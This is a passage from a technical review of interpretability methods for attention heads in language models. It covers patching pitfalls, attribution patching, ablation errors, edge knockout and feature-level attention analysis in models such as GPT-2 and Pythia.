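*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes several mechanisms at the level of single heads. One is anti-erasure, in which later neurons normally cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to the logit difference and later neurons cancel 0.3 of it, removing the head also stops the cancellation, so the logit difference falls by 0.7 instead of 1. Copy suppression heads such as 10.7 can have the same effect because they suppress a prediction that the removed head helped to make.

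Self-repair can also come from the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and has a larger effect. For example, suppose the stream contributes 7 to the logit difference before a division by 2, which gives 3.5, and one head supplies 2 of the 7. Without that head, the result should be 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, a loss of 1. But if the stream also shrinks by 10%, the result is 5 ÷ 1.8, or about 2.78, and the loss is about 0.72. Anti-erasure and normalisation can both produce self-repair without another head taking over the lost function, so self-repair isn't good evidence that a model has a backup for that function.

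Comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect can reveal when patching is misleading. A name mover has a large direct effect but a small total effect, whereas a head that writes nothing useful has little of either. Ablating one head at a time and letting the rest of the model recompute measures only the total effect, so it can't distinguish the two.

Patching components in groups avoids some of the compensation but makes the result harder to assign to any one component. When Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers at once in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. They suggest that the layers may do part of the computation together, or that a joint patch keeps corrupted information from flowing between them.

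### Information that doesn't change between the prompts

A patch only carries over what differs between the two prompts, so a head that reads the same vectors with the same weights in both has a patching effect of exactly zero, even if the model relies on it. Zhang and Nanda point out that no choice of output measure can reveal a head that the intervention doesn't affect.

In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 write information about the first "John" at the next position, S1+1, where the induction heads' keys use it. A common counterfactual changes only the second "John" to "Mary". GPT-2 reads from left to right, so this change can't affect anything at S1+1. Both heads write the same vectors there on both prompts, so patching them has no effect. Wang's team could find the two heads because they replaced all the names, including the first "John".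 The heads' attention to S1 is the same under either counterfactual, and it correctly shows where they read.

Corrupting only S2 also made the name movers hard to find. Zhang and Nanda patched the output of each head in GPT-2 small, averaged the effect over 500 sentences, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They detected at most one of the three name movers in most versions of the experiment. When they corrupted S1 and IO instead, almost every version found all three. They recommend trying several choices of which tokens to corrupt, since each lets patching trace different information. Failing to detect a head in every version is much stronger evidence that it is irrelevant than failing to detect it in one.

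### Noise or a different name

Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2 in two ways. They either replaced the token, which gives another ordinary indirect-object sentence, or added noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. The table gives the number of heads they detected in each class of Wang's circuit.

| Corruption | Output measure | Name movers (3) | Duplicate-token (2) | S-inhibition (4) | Negative name movers (2) | Induction (2) |
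|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Token replacement | logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise | logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All the detected heads belong to the published circuit, so the main error is failing to detect other heads in it. But noise also gave the wrong sign for head 0.10, the weaker duplicate-token head, which appeared to hurt the model's answer although Wang's evidence indicates that it helps. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention from S2 to S1 had largely disappeared under noise. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy vector directly.

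The problem is clearer in the name movers. On clean sentences, they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on IO. After token replacement, they attend in the same way with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, they put 0.26 on IO and 0.21 on S1, so their attention no longer clearly favors one name. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally influence where the name movers attend. The logit difference recovered to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery.

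Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the name. The attention patterns were the best diagnostic here, because one couldn't tell from the patching scores alone which version of the experiment had disturbed the model. They recommend token replacement, and noise only when no similar token of the same length exists.

The choice of corruption also affects results outside this circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual questions. With noise, they found a clear peak around layer 16, as earlier research had, but with token replacement the peak was hardly visible. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under token replacement. They don't claim that the noise result is false. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

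### Measures that can't move

The table above shows that token replacement, with probability as the measure, found only one of the two negative name movers and missed head 11.10. After the names were swapped, the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so a head that lowers the answer's score could reduce its probability by at most 0.03. Detection required a fall of about 0.027, but head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022. Under noise, the starting probability was 0.13, which left more room for it to fall.

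Zhang and Nanda deliberately made the problem worse by using the sentences with three unrelated names. The probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and they could detect both negative heads with logit difference but neither with probability. They therefore advise against using probability as the measure.

Accuracy is an even coarser measure. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on two artificial tasks. In the copying task, the model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, then has to supply the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it has to give sums of numbers from 1 to 20. Accuracy was 99.5% on copying and 0% on arithmetic. No ablation can lower a score of 0%, and when accuracy is near 100%, ablating an important head may not change which word the model ranks first. Huang instead used the log-probability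 of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic and could rise or fall on both tasks.

### Why fast estimates miss sharp attention

Patching every component separately is expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Each one would need its own run. Attribution patching (AtP) replaces these runs with an estimate from the gradient, which says how much the output would change if an internal value changed slightly. Writing $n$ for the value and $\mathcal{L}$ for the output measure, the estimated effect is

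$$\left(n_{\text{counterfactual}} - n_{\text{clean}}\right)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

This needs two forward runs and one backward run for all the components together. It works well if the output changes roughly linearly between the two values.

Attention weights don't change linearly with attention scores, so a linear estimate of a patch's effect can be far too small. If only one key's score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat where the weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose an attention score of 7 on "Mary" gives a weight of 0.999 in the clean run, and patching the query lowers the score to −1, which gives a weight of 0.269. The weight falls by 0.73, but the slope of the curve at a score of 7 is only 0.00091, so the linear estimate is a fall of 8 × 0.00091, or about 0.007. If each unit of attention on "Mary" adds 3 to the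 logit difference, the estimated loss is 0.02 and the actual loss is 2.19.

This failure is worst for heads with the clearest attention patterns. When a head puts nearly all of its weight on one token, the softmax is nearly flat, so attribution patching can score the head's query or key near zero. Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and true rankings in Pythia-12B and found many such false negatives among keys and queries. In many of these cases, the true patch also changed the attention weights by a large amount, so a researcher could have suspected from the attention pattern that the estimate was wrong.

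Their corrected method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly. For a query, it combines the counterfactual query with the clean keys to get the patched attention weights, and only then uses a gradient:

$$\left(A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{clean}}\right)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

In the example, this gives −0.73 × 3 = −2.19, the correct value. Keys need a similar correction. The whole correction takes less compute than two extra forward runs, and it accounted for most of the improvement on the attention components in the Pythia-12B comparison. The rest of the computation is a linear approximation, so the correction would be less accurate if later layers responded sharply to the head's new output.

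AtP\* also deals with components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large, the total becomes 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. To prevent this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. The estimates for three MLP components improved the most, and two of those components had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects.

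Neither correction removes the problems of patching itself. AtP\* approximates the effect of patching each component with a given counterfactual, so the previous-token heads would still score zero at S1+1 if only S2 changed. Kramár's team use the estimates to decide which components to actually patch first. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large an effect the estimates could have missed.

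### Patching one direction can create an effect

A positive result can also be misleading. To find which part of a component's output carries a piece of information, researchers often patch only one direction in that output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the model's answer in the expected way through a direction the model doesn't normally use.

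Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be a component's activations on prompts A and B, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$a_B + \left(v^\top a_A - v^\top a_B\right)v$$

The illusion needs two perpendicular directions. The activation's value along the disconnected direction differs between the prompts but can't affect anything later in the model. Its value along the dormant direction could change the answer but is the same on both prompts. Patching along the diagonal between them, $v = (v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})/\sqrt{2}$, mixes the two.

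Suppose the value along the disconnected direction is 3 on prompt A and −3 on prompt B, and the value along the dormant direction is 0 on both. Patching along $v$ from A into B adds 3 to each value. The disconnected value moves from −3 to 0, which has no effect. The dormant value moves from 0 to 3, a value it doesn't have on either prompt, and the model's answer changes. It then looks as if $v$ carries the information that distinguishes A from B. Replacing the component's whole activation would expose the error, because the dormant value would stay at 0.

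Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in the indirect-object task by using gradient descent to search for a direction whose patch has the desired effect on the output. The direction they found, in an MLP layer, seemed to encode the positions of the names in the sentence, although the layer as a whole contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components. These layers might really contain two directions that cancel each other out, but Makelov's team think it implausible that so many layers would.

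The problem is probably less severe inside a single head. GPT-2 small's MLPs have 3,072 hidden values that a matrix reduces to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the MLP's output. A head's 64 values are expanded to 768, so no direction has to be lost. Still, a misleading patching result could lead someone tracing how the S-inhibition heads communicate with the name movers to wrongly add an MLP to the route. Makelov's team found one direction that carries the same position information and confirmed its role with further experiments. They also argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

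### Ablating the wrong thing

One simpler fault is zeroing the wrong numbers. GPT-2's code computes all twelve heads of a layer together, joins their results into one vector of 12 × 64 numbers, and multiplies it by an output matrix. To remove head 3, a researcher has to zero its 64 numbers before this multiplication. Zeroing 64 numbers afterwards deletes an arbitrary slice of the layer's output, to which every head has contributed.

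Huang found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences on the copying task. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects from the faulty and correct versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions had none of their five most important heads in common. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five again didn't overlap. A researcher using the faulty code would probably find that attention and ablation disagree, and might well conclude that attention was at fault.

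The correct version also needs careful reading, although the effect is real. It ranked heads 0.0, 0.7, 1.3, 11.0 and 0.10 highest. On new examples from the copying task, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The rankings from the two halves of the data had a rank correlation of 0.974.

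The list doesn't include 5.5 or 6.9, the induction heads of the indirect-object circuit. Both showed the induction attention pattern in Wang's test on repeated random tokens, and Huang's task needs the same kind of copying. The inputs differed, since Huang used four ordinary English words. But the most likely explanation for the heads' absence, which Huang didn't test, is that other induction heads can compensate for removing either one, while removing a first-layer head disturbs many later components.

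In Huang's specificity check, ablating the five heads also hurt the arithmetic answers, and it hurt copying by only 0.139 more. Compared with random sets of heads, that gap had a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the gap shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. These heads matter to GPT-2 small, but Huang's results give little reason to think that they do the copying. The attention patterns of heads 5.5 and 6.9 are better evidence about which heads attend to the earlier word.

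Huang also used zero ablation, and notes that some of the effect may come from the unnatural value instead of the lost computation.

### Sinks with a causal effect

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a different mismatch in Pythia, a family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They looked for the first checkpoint that could do a task, such as continuing a repeated sequence or identifying an indirect object. They then copied one head's attention pattern from that checkpoint into the same head in the previous checkpoint. The head stays in the model and applies the new attention pattern to its old values, although they call this an ablation.

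Baherwani's team ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Many of the highest-ranked heads, especially in early checkpoints, behaved as attention sinks, with every token attending to the first one. The sink seems more likely to work as a gate here too, with the new pattern keeping out interference from other tokens, than to supply the answer from the first token.

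The team removed sinks from the ranking before interpreting it. Sinks form gradually, so looking for heads that attend most to the first token wasn't enough. They discarded any head whose weight on the first token rose for every token in the prompt. Among the remaining heads, they found recognisable patterns such as attending to the previous token. Forcing the new patterns on up to 16 heads at once recovered much of the later checkpoint's performance. This is good causal evidence that attention patterns matter for learning the task, but the list of important heads depended on reading the patterns as well as on the intervention.

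### Is ablation the strongest evidence?

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, call head ablation "the strongest available method" for validating explanations of how a model works. They argue that a heatmap shows only a correlation, but if removing a head damages performance, the head must have been contributing to it. They concede that ablation can create unusual internal states, that one head may have several functions, and that backup heads may appear only after an ablation.

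Kadem and Zheng are right that an ablation is better evidence than a heatmap that a head has some effect. The limitations they concede matter more for null results and for claims about what a head does. Their criterion is that removing an important component should substantially lower performance. The three name movers in GPT-2 small fail it, since the model loses only 5% of its logit difference without them. The criterion assumes that a head's importance doesn't depend on the other heads, and they acknowledge that this assumption often fails in neural networks.

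Huang is more cautious and ranks causal claims by strength. Correlation is the weakest, followed by an effect of intervention, then evidence that the head contributes to one task in particular, and finally the head's role in the mechanism. For the five heads in GPT-2 small, Huang claims only an effect of intervention.

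## Does a head's effect come from where it looks or from what it copies?

Removing a head or patching its whole output changes both where it reads and what it copies. A head's output can differ between two prompts because it attends to different positions, because those positions hold different information, or both. Researchers can test these explanations separately by patching only the attention pattern or only the values.

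### Patching the pattern or the values

We can know where a model stores information without knowing what its heads do with it. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda ran GPT-2 small on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and on a corrupted prompt with "Mary" in place of the second "John". He copied the clean residual stream into the corrupted run at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only the patch at the second "John" (S2) restored the answer. During layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token (END), and no position in between mattered.

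The result fits the S-inhibition heads, which are in layers 7 and 8 and read from S2. But Nanda points out that it would also fit a different mechanism, in which heads in those layers copy the name "John" to END and later heads copy every earlier name except "John".

Patching a head's pattern and values separately gives more detail:

1. Run both prompts and store every head's attention pattern and value vectors.
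2. Run the corrupted prompt again. At the chosen head, use the clean pattern with the corrupted values, let all later layers recompute, and measure the logit difference.
3. Do the same with the clean values and the corrupted pattern.
4. Compare both results with the effect of patching the head's whole output.

Let $A_j$ and $v_j$ be the head's weight on position $j$ and the value vector there in the clean run, and let $A'_j$ and $v'_j$ be the same quantities in the corrupted run. Leaving out the output matrix, the difference between the head's two outputs is

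$$\sum_j A_j v_j - \sum_j A'_j v'_j = \sum_j (A_j - A'_j)\,v'_j + \sum_j A'_j\,(v_j - v'_j) + \sum_j (A_j - A'_j)(v_j - v'_j)$$

Patching the pattern restores the first sum on the right, and patching the values restores the second. The third sum appears only when both the pattern and the values are clean. The table gives the contributions of three invented heads to the logit difference.

| What the head does | Clean run | Corrupted run | Only pattern patched | Only values patched |
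|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to a different name on each prompt | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Attends equally to the same token, whose content has changed | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Attends to a token strongly, and finds useful content there, only on the clean prompt | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The last head gives the token a weight of 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.1 on the corrupted one. The token's effect per unit of attention is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching only the clean attention weight into the corrupted run recovers none of the head's effect, and patching only the clean effect per unit of attention recovers a ninth of it. So small scores on both patches don't show that a head is unimportant unless patching its whole output also gives a small score.

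If the pattern matters, we can patch the query or the keys and recompute the softmax. If the clean query restores the pattern, the relevant earlier component wrote to the position the head attends from, such as END. If the clean keys restore it, the component wrote to a position the head can attend to. The query and keys can also interact, because the attention score is their product. Suppose the query and the key at one position are both 2 on the clean prompt and both −2 on the corrupted one. The score is 4 on both prompts, so the head attends in the same way, but patching only the query changes the score to −4. Patching both keeps the score at 4 and avoids this misleading result.

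### The indirect-object heads

Nanda's pair of prompts lets us work out much of the answer for the indirect-object circuit before running the model. The prompts first differ at S2, so every vector at an earlier position is identical in the two runs.

The name movers attend from END to the names IO and S1. The keys and values at those positions are the same on both prompts, so the name movers' effect can only come through their attention patterns, and specifically through the query at END (apart from any attention to S2 or later tokens). This agrees with the attention weights Zhang and Nanda measured, in which the two names swapped roles after S2 changed.

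The duplicate-token and induction heads also affect the output through their attention patterns. At S2, they attend to S1 and the token after it, respectively. Changing S2 to "Mary" leaves those tokens unchanged but changes the heads' queries, so they attend to the first "Mary" and the token after it instead.

The S-inhibition heads should attend mainly to S2 in both prompts, but the vector at S2 differs between the prompts. Their effect therefore comes through their values, as Wang and colleagues also found by patching paths into these heads.

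Information about the repeated name first determines where the early heads attend from S2. The S-inhibition heads then copy the result to END as content, which determines where the name movers attend from there. An attention heatmap comparing the two prompts would show a clear change in the early heads and name movers but almost none in the S-inhibition heads, although all three groups are necessary.

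This division of roles partly depends on the choice of prompts. Patching the keys at the two names would have no effect here, although Franco's team found that name mover 9.9 relies on those keys in sentences where the indirect object comes second. Swapping the order of the first two names in the counterfactual would change the keys, so patching could then detect this reliance.

A single pair of prompts can also mislead because the model is slightly biased towards some names. Nanda reports that a constant in the last normalisation step raises the logit for "John" relative to "Mary" by about 1, a third of the total logit difference of 3. His exploratory notebook for TransformerLens, his software library for such experiments, uses eight prompts in pairs so that biases like this one cancel.

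### Blocking one connection

Edge knockout tests whether a head needs to attend to a position by setting its attention score there to minus infinity. When this stops position $i$ from reading position $j$, the softmax divides every other weight in the row by $1 - A_{ij}$. A researcher could instead set the weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged. The two methods give very different results when position $j$ is an attention sink. The invented head from earlier gives 90% of its attention to an almost empty first token, 8% to IO and 2% to the subject, and contributes 0.378 to the logit difference. Knocking out its edge to the first token raises the other two weights to 80% and 20%, so its contribution grows roughly tenfold, whereas zeroing the weight after the softmax leaves the contribution nearly unchanged.

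| Blocked position | Contribution with rescaling | Contribution without rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| IO | −0.11 | −0.10 |

Blocking attention to the first token increases attention to the names only if the remaining weights are rescaled. Blocking attention to IO has nearly the same effect with or without rescaling, because IO had little weight to redistribute. Running both versions would separate the effect of what a token supplies from the effect of the attention it draws away from other tokens, but without rescaling, the attention weights in a row no longer sum to 1, which never happens in the normal model.

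Edge knockout is best known from research on factual recall. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how models complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the relation words ("is owned by"), in several neighbouring layers at a time. Information from the relation words reached the last position before information from the subject. They argue that early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token, and that attention heads then extract the one that completes the statement.

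Blocking attention in several layers at once prevents a head in the next layer from reading the same information instead, but it doesn't identify which head moved the information. A knockout can also miss an indirect route. If an earlier head has already copied the information from the subject to a word in between, the last position can still read that copy when its attention to the subject is blocked.

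### Removing a head while keeping attention fixed

A head may affect the answer by changing where later heads attend. Pattern-preserving ablation removes that influence by running the model twice. The first run leaves every head intact and stores all the attention patterns. The second run removes the chosen head, but every other head uses its stored pattern. The removal can still change the values that later heads copy and the inputs to later MLPs, but not where those heads attend.

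In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) studied why a language model's predictions match human reading times less well after a certain point in training, and whether attention heads that form around that point are responsible. They removed heads one at a time and checked whether the match improved. Ordinary and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results, so they reported the pattern-preserving results. The effects of particular heads were mixed across models and reading datasets, and they conclude that changes in how the model learns afterwards explain the worsening match better than the heads do.

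The choice of ablation may still matter for tracing a circuit, because the similar results are for reading-time predictions, which average over many words and many kinds of computation. In the indirect-object circuit, the two methods should give very different results for the S-inhibition heads. An ordinary ablation lets the name movers shift their attention towards "John". With stored attention patterns, the name movers would keep attending to "Mary", and the S-inhibition heads would look almost irrelevant.

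The comparison could also show whether the backup name movers attend more to "Mary" when the main ones are missing or just write more of what they already read. If the backups rely on a change in attention, pattern-preserving ablation of the name movers should hurt performance much more than ordinary ablation.

### Attention as the thing to explain

An experimenter can also measure a head's attention instead of the model's answer. Wang's team did this when they patched the S-inhibition heads and found that the name movers' attention moved. In a related study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues examined how Chinchilla, a much larger model, answers multiple-choice questions. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise that letter's score.

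The heatmap shows which letter these heads attend to, but not the features they use to find it. Lieberum's team found that they could reduce the heads' queries, keys and values to much smaller subspaces without losing performance on the usual answer labels. The query and key subspaces seemed partly to represent a token's place in a list, such as being the third item. This explanation only partly held when they randomised the labels. A head's attention pattern can therefore be clear on one kind of prompt while the features that produce it remain uncertain.

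### Changing attention across a whole model

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the idea that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) relay information through a sentence. They added a bonus of up to 2 to the attention score of every function token before the softmax, in every head and layer, and checked whether the model's predictions improved.

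They first checked that the bonus changed the attention. With a bonus of 2, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%, but absolute increases of only 0.0018 and 0.0027.

Predictions in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B didn't change noticeably. LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, but this result comes from only two random seeds. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses at different distances roughly cancelled out.

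Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens help through what their hidden states compute, "not through the attention they receive". This is too strong, because a function token's hidden state can affect other positions only through attention. They found that giving every function token more attention doesn't improve predictions, which may only mean that the heads already attended to these tokens enough.

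The intervention also pushed all heads in the same direction, including any that normally ignore function tokens for good reason. Dangal and Shakya verified the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but they report no effect on predictions at 40 to 90 tokens. Targeted interventions have had much larger effects, as when Merullo's team changed where four heads in GPT-2 medium attended on the coloured-objects task.

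Dangal and Shakya have better evidence against using average attention as a measure of memory. Averaged over all layers and heads, GPT-2's attention weight on a token 80 positions back was 92% lower than on a token five positions back, compared with 82% lower in OPT-1.3B. The rate at which attention fell with distance didn't predict which models were better at recalling one of four invented names when the other three served as distractors. The averages are also easy to distort. At a distance of exactly 100 tokens, LLaMA-3.2-1B's average weight was more than three times its value at five tokens, because the sampled position coincided with the first token, an attention sink.

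### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

The experiments so far can show that a head's attention pattern matters, and whether the query or the keys control it. To explain the pattern, a researcher also needs to know which information in the query matched which information in the key.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which produced the unhelpful explanation of "Aunt Sally", freeze the attention patterns so that the features' influences on one another can be added together. This also hides which heads carried each influence.

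Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Suppose the position where the head reads has features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the position it might attend to has features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$. Before the softmax, the attention score is

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\; f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_j \;+\; \text{terms for biases and reconstruction errors}$$

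Each term in the sum is a QK attribution and belongs to one pair of features. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs raised or lowered the attention score most.

A query feature affects attention only if an earlier token has a matching key feature. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks a model's weight matrices into small subcomponents, describes a subcomponent of a first-layer query matrix that responds strongly to forms of the verb "to be". In some sentences, including "The inner product can be written as", it responded strongly but wasn't causally important, because no earlier token had a matching subcomponent on the key side. A query subcomponent's response, like an attention weight, can therefore be strong without having a causal effect.

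To decide which scores are worth explaining, Kamath's team also calculate how much of the link between two features passes through each head. If a feature with strength $a_s$ and direction $v_s$ influences a later feature with strength $a_t$ and direction $v_t$, the head's share is

$$a_s\,a_t\,\left(v_t^\top W_O W_V\, v_s\right) A_{ts}$$

A head's loading depends on both where the head looks and what it copies. It includes the attention weight $A_{ts}$, but a head with a high weight still gets a small loading if what it copies barely affects the later feature. Computing loadings requires a separate set of features for each layer, because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. The drawback is that influences passing through MLPs are no longer linear, so some may hold only for the particular prompt.

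In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads with high loadings combined two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath's team tested this by weakening the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads used them to compute attention, so what the heads would copy from "Sally" stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku then predicted generic names for an aunt instead of repeating "Sally". This is good evidence that the heads affected the prediction through where they attended.

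They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all the heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. Kamath and colleagues suspect that a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. The result supports that explanation and shows that some self-repair works through changes in attention patterns.

### When attending is itself the message

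Another example from Kamath's team shows most clearly that a head's effect can come from whether it attends at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow and "No" when asked to confirm that it is red. The researchers expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

On both prompts, the features that led to the answer came largely from the token "banana", and they didn't differ in a way that would explain the opposite answers. The prompts differed in which heads carried these features. Kamath and colleagues call one group concordance heads, because a match between "yellow" and "banana" raises their attention score. A mismatch, such as "red" and "banana", raises the attention score of the other group, the discordance heads. The two groups' OV circuits then turn similar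 information from "banana" into different features, one for a plausible property and the other for a statement that doesn't fit.

To test this, they changed the heads' queries on the "yellow" prompt by weakening a feature for yellow and strengthening one for red. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also appeared to check sums such as "18+5=23".

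These experiments show that the heads can change the model's answer, but not that they alone determine it on ordinary prompts. Scaling the output of a single head was enough to reverse the answer, but such a large artificial change can have effects that the head normally doesn't. Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering than the reverse, and Kamath's team suggest that the model may need several kinds of match before it accepts a statement.

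### Finding the signals that make a head attend

Attention-causal communication gets its directions from the head's own weights instead of from a trained autoencoder. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split the QK matrix of a head with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a head that reads from position $d$ and attends to position $s$, the attention score becomes

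$$x_d^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s = \sum_{k=1}^{64} (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s)$$

Each term has one direction for the query side, $u_k$, and one for the key side, $v_k$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 terms, but typically 20 or fewer, and often only two or three, account for the score at a given pair of positions. Franco and Crovella treat the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise and discard it. If the terms are 6, 4, 1, 0.5, −0.7 and −1, the last four add up to −0.2, so only the 6 and the 4 are signal. Earlier heads that write strongly in the directions of the remaining terms probably cause the attention.

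ACC++, the later version by Franco and colleagues, treats each combination of an earlier component and a query direction as a candidate signal. For name mover 9.9 attending from END to IO, the earlier components are 108 heads, nine MLPs and the initial vector. Combining each with 64 directions gives about 7,500 candidates. ACC++ calculates how much each candidate adds to the score of every position the head can attend to. It ranks the candidates by how much they raise the weight on IO after the softmax, then removes them from the top until that weight falls below the threshold. On the key side, removing a signal removes it from every position at once.

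The ranking uses integrated gradients, which average a candidate's effect while all the scores rise together from zero to their actual values. If candidate $i$ adds $C_{ij}$ to the score of position $j$, its importance for the weight on $s$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\left(C_{is} - \sum_j p_j(t)\,C_{ij}\right)dt$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the weight on position $j$ at stage $t$. A signal that adds 5 to every position's score gets an importance of zero, because it doesn't help IO compete with the other positions. QK attributions don't take this competition into account automatically.

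The threshold depends on how many positions the head can attend to. On the indirect-object task, Franco's team set it at 2.5 times an even share of attention, so a head at the fifteenth token stops counting as attending to the indirect object when its weight there falls below 2.5/15, or about 0.17. They chose this value from the distribution of attention weights and acknowledge that it is a heuristic. A lower threshold produces larger circuits. ACC++ also ranks the candidates only once, so the set it removes isn't necessarily the smallest sufficient one.

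### What ACC++ found

On the indirect-object task, ACC++ produced much smaller circuits than the original method, ACC, and most of the ACC++ signals used a single direction. The table gives the average size of the circuit for one sentence.

| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
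| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Signals that explain an attention weight may not affect the model's answer. ACC++ partly addresses this by starting from components that directly affect the answer's logit. When Franco's team removed or strengthened the signals, task performance changed far more than it did with random signals. The residual stream barely changed (cosine similarity of about 0.99 before and after), so the effect on performance probably didn't come from putting the model into an unusual state.

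Franco's team traced circuits for 3,000 sentences, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The circuits split by name order in GPT-2 small and by wording in Pythia-160M, but didn't group clearly by either in Gemma-2 2B. There may be no standard circuit for the task that researchers could look up for a new model, or even for a new sentence.

In Pythia, head 4.5's attention could explain one difference between wordings. A sentence saying that two people "were commuting to the station" contains "to" twice, and the second "to" introduces the indirect object. Head 4.5 attends from this second "to" to itself and marks it as the start of a new phrase. In the sentence about working at a store, which has only one "to", the head doesn't play this extra role.

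Name mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small works on both name orders, but it receives different signals in each. The query-side signals for the two orders have a negative cosine similarity, and the key-side signals have a similarity near zero. Induction head 5.9, by contrast, receives almost identical signals in both. The heatmap of 9.9 shows it attending to the indirect object in either order, so an average over both would wrongly suggest a single mechanism.

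Franco's team then studied English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the heads and MLPs in the circuits were the same in every language, but many of the signals were specific to one language. Circuits for related languages were more alike. The correlation between circuit distance and distance in the languages' family tree was 0.88, but with only six pairs of languages, this is suggestive at best.

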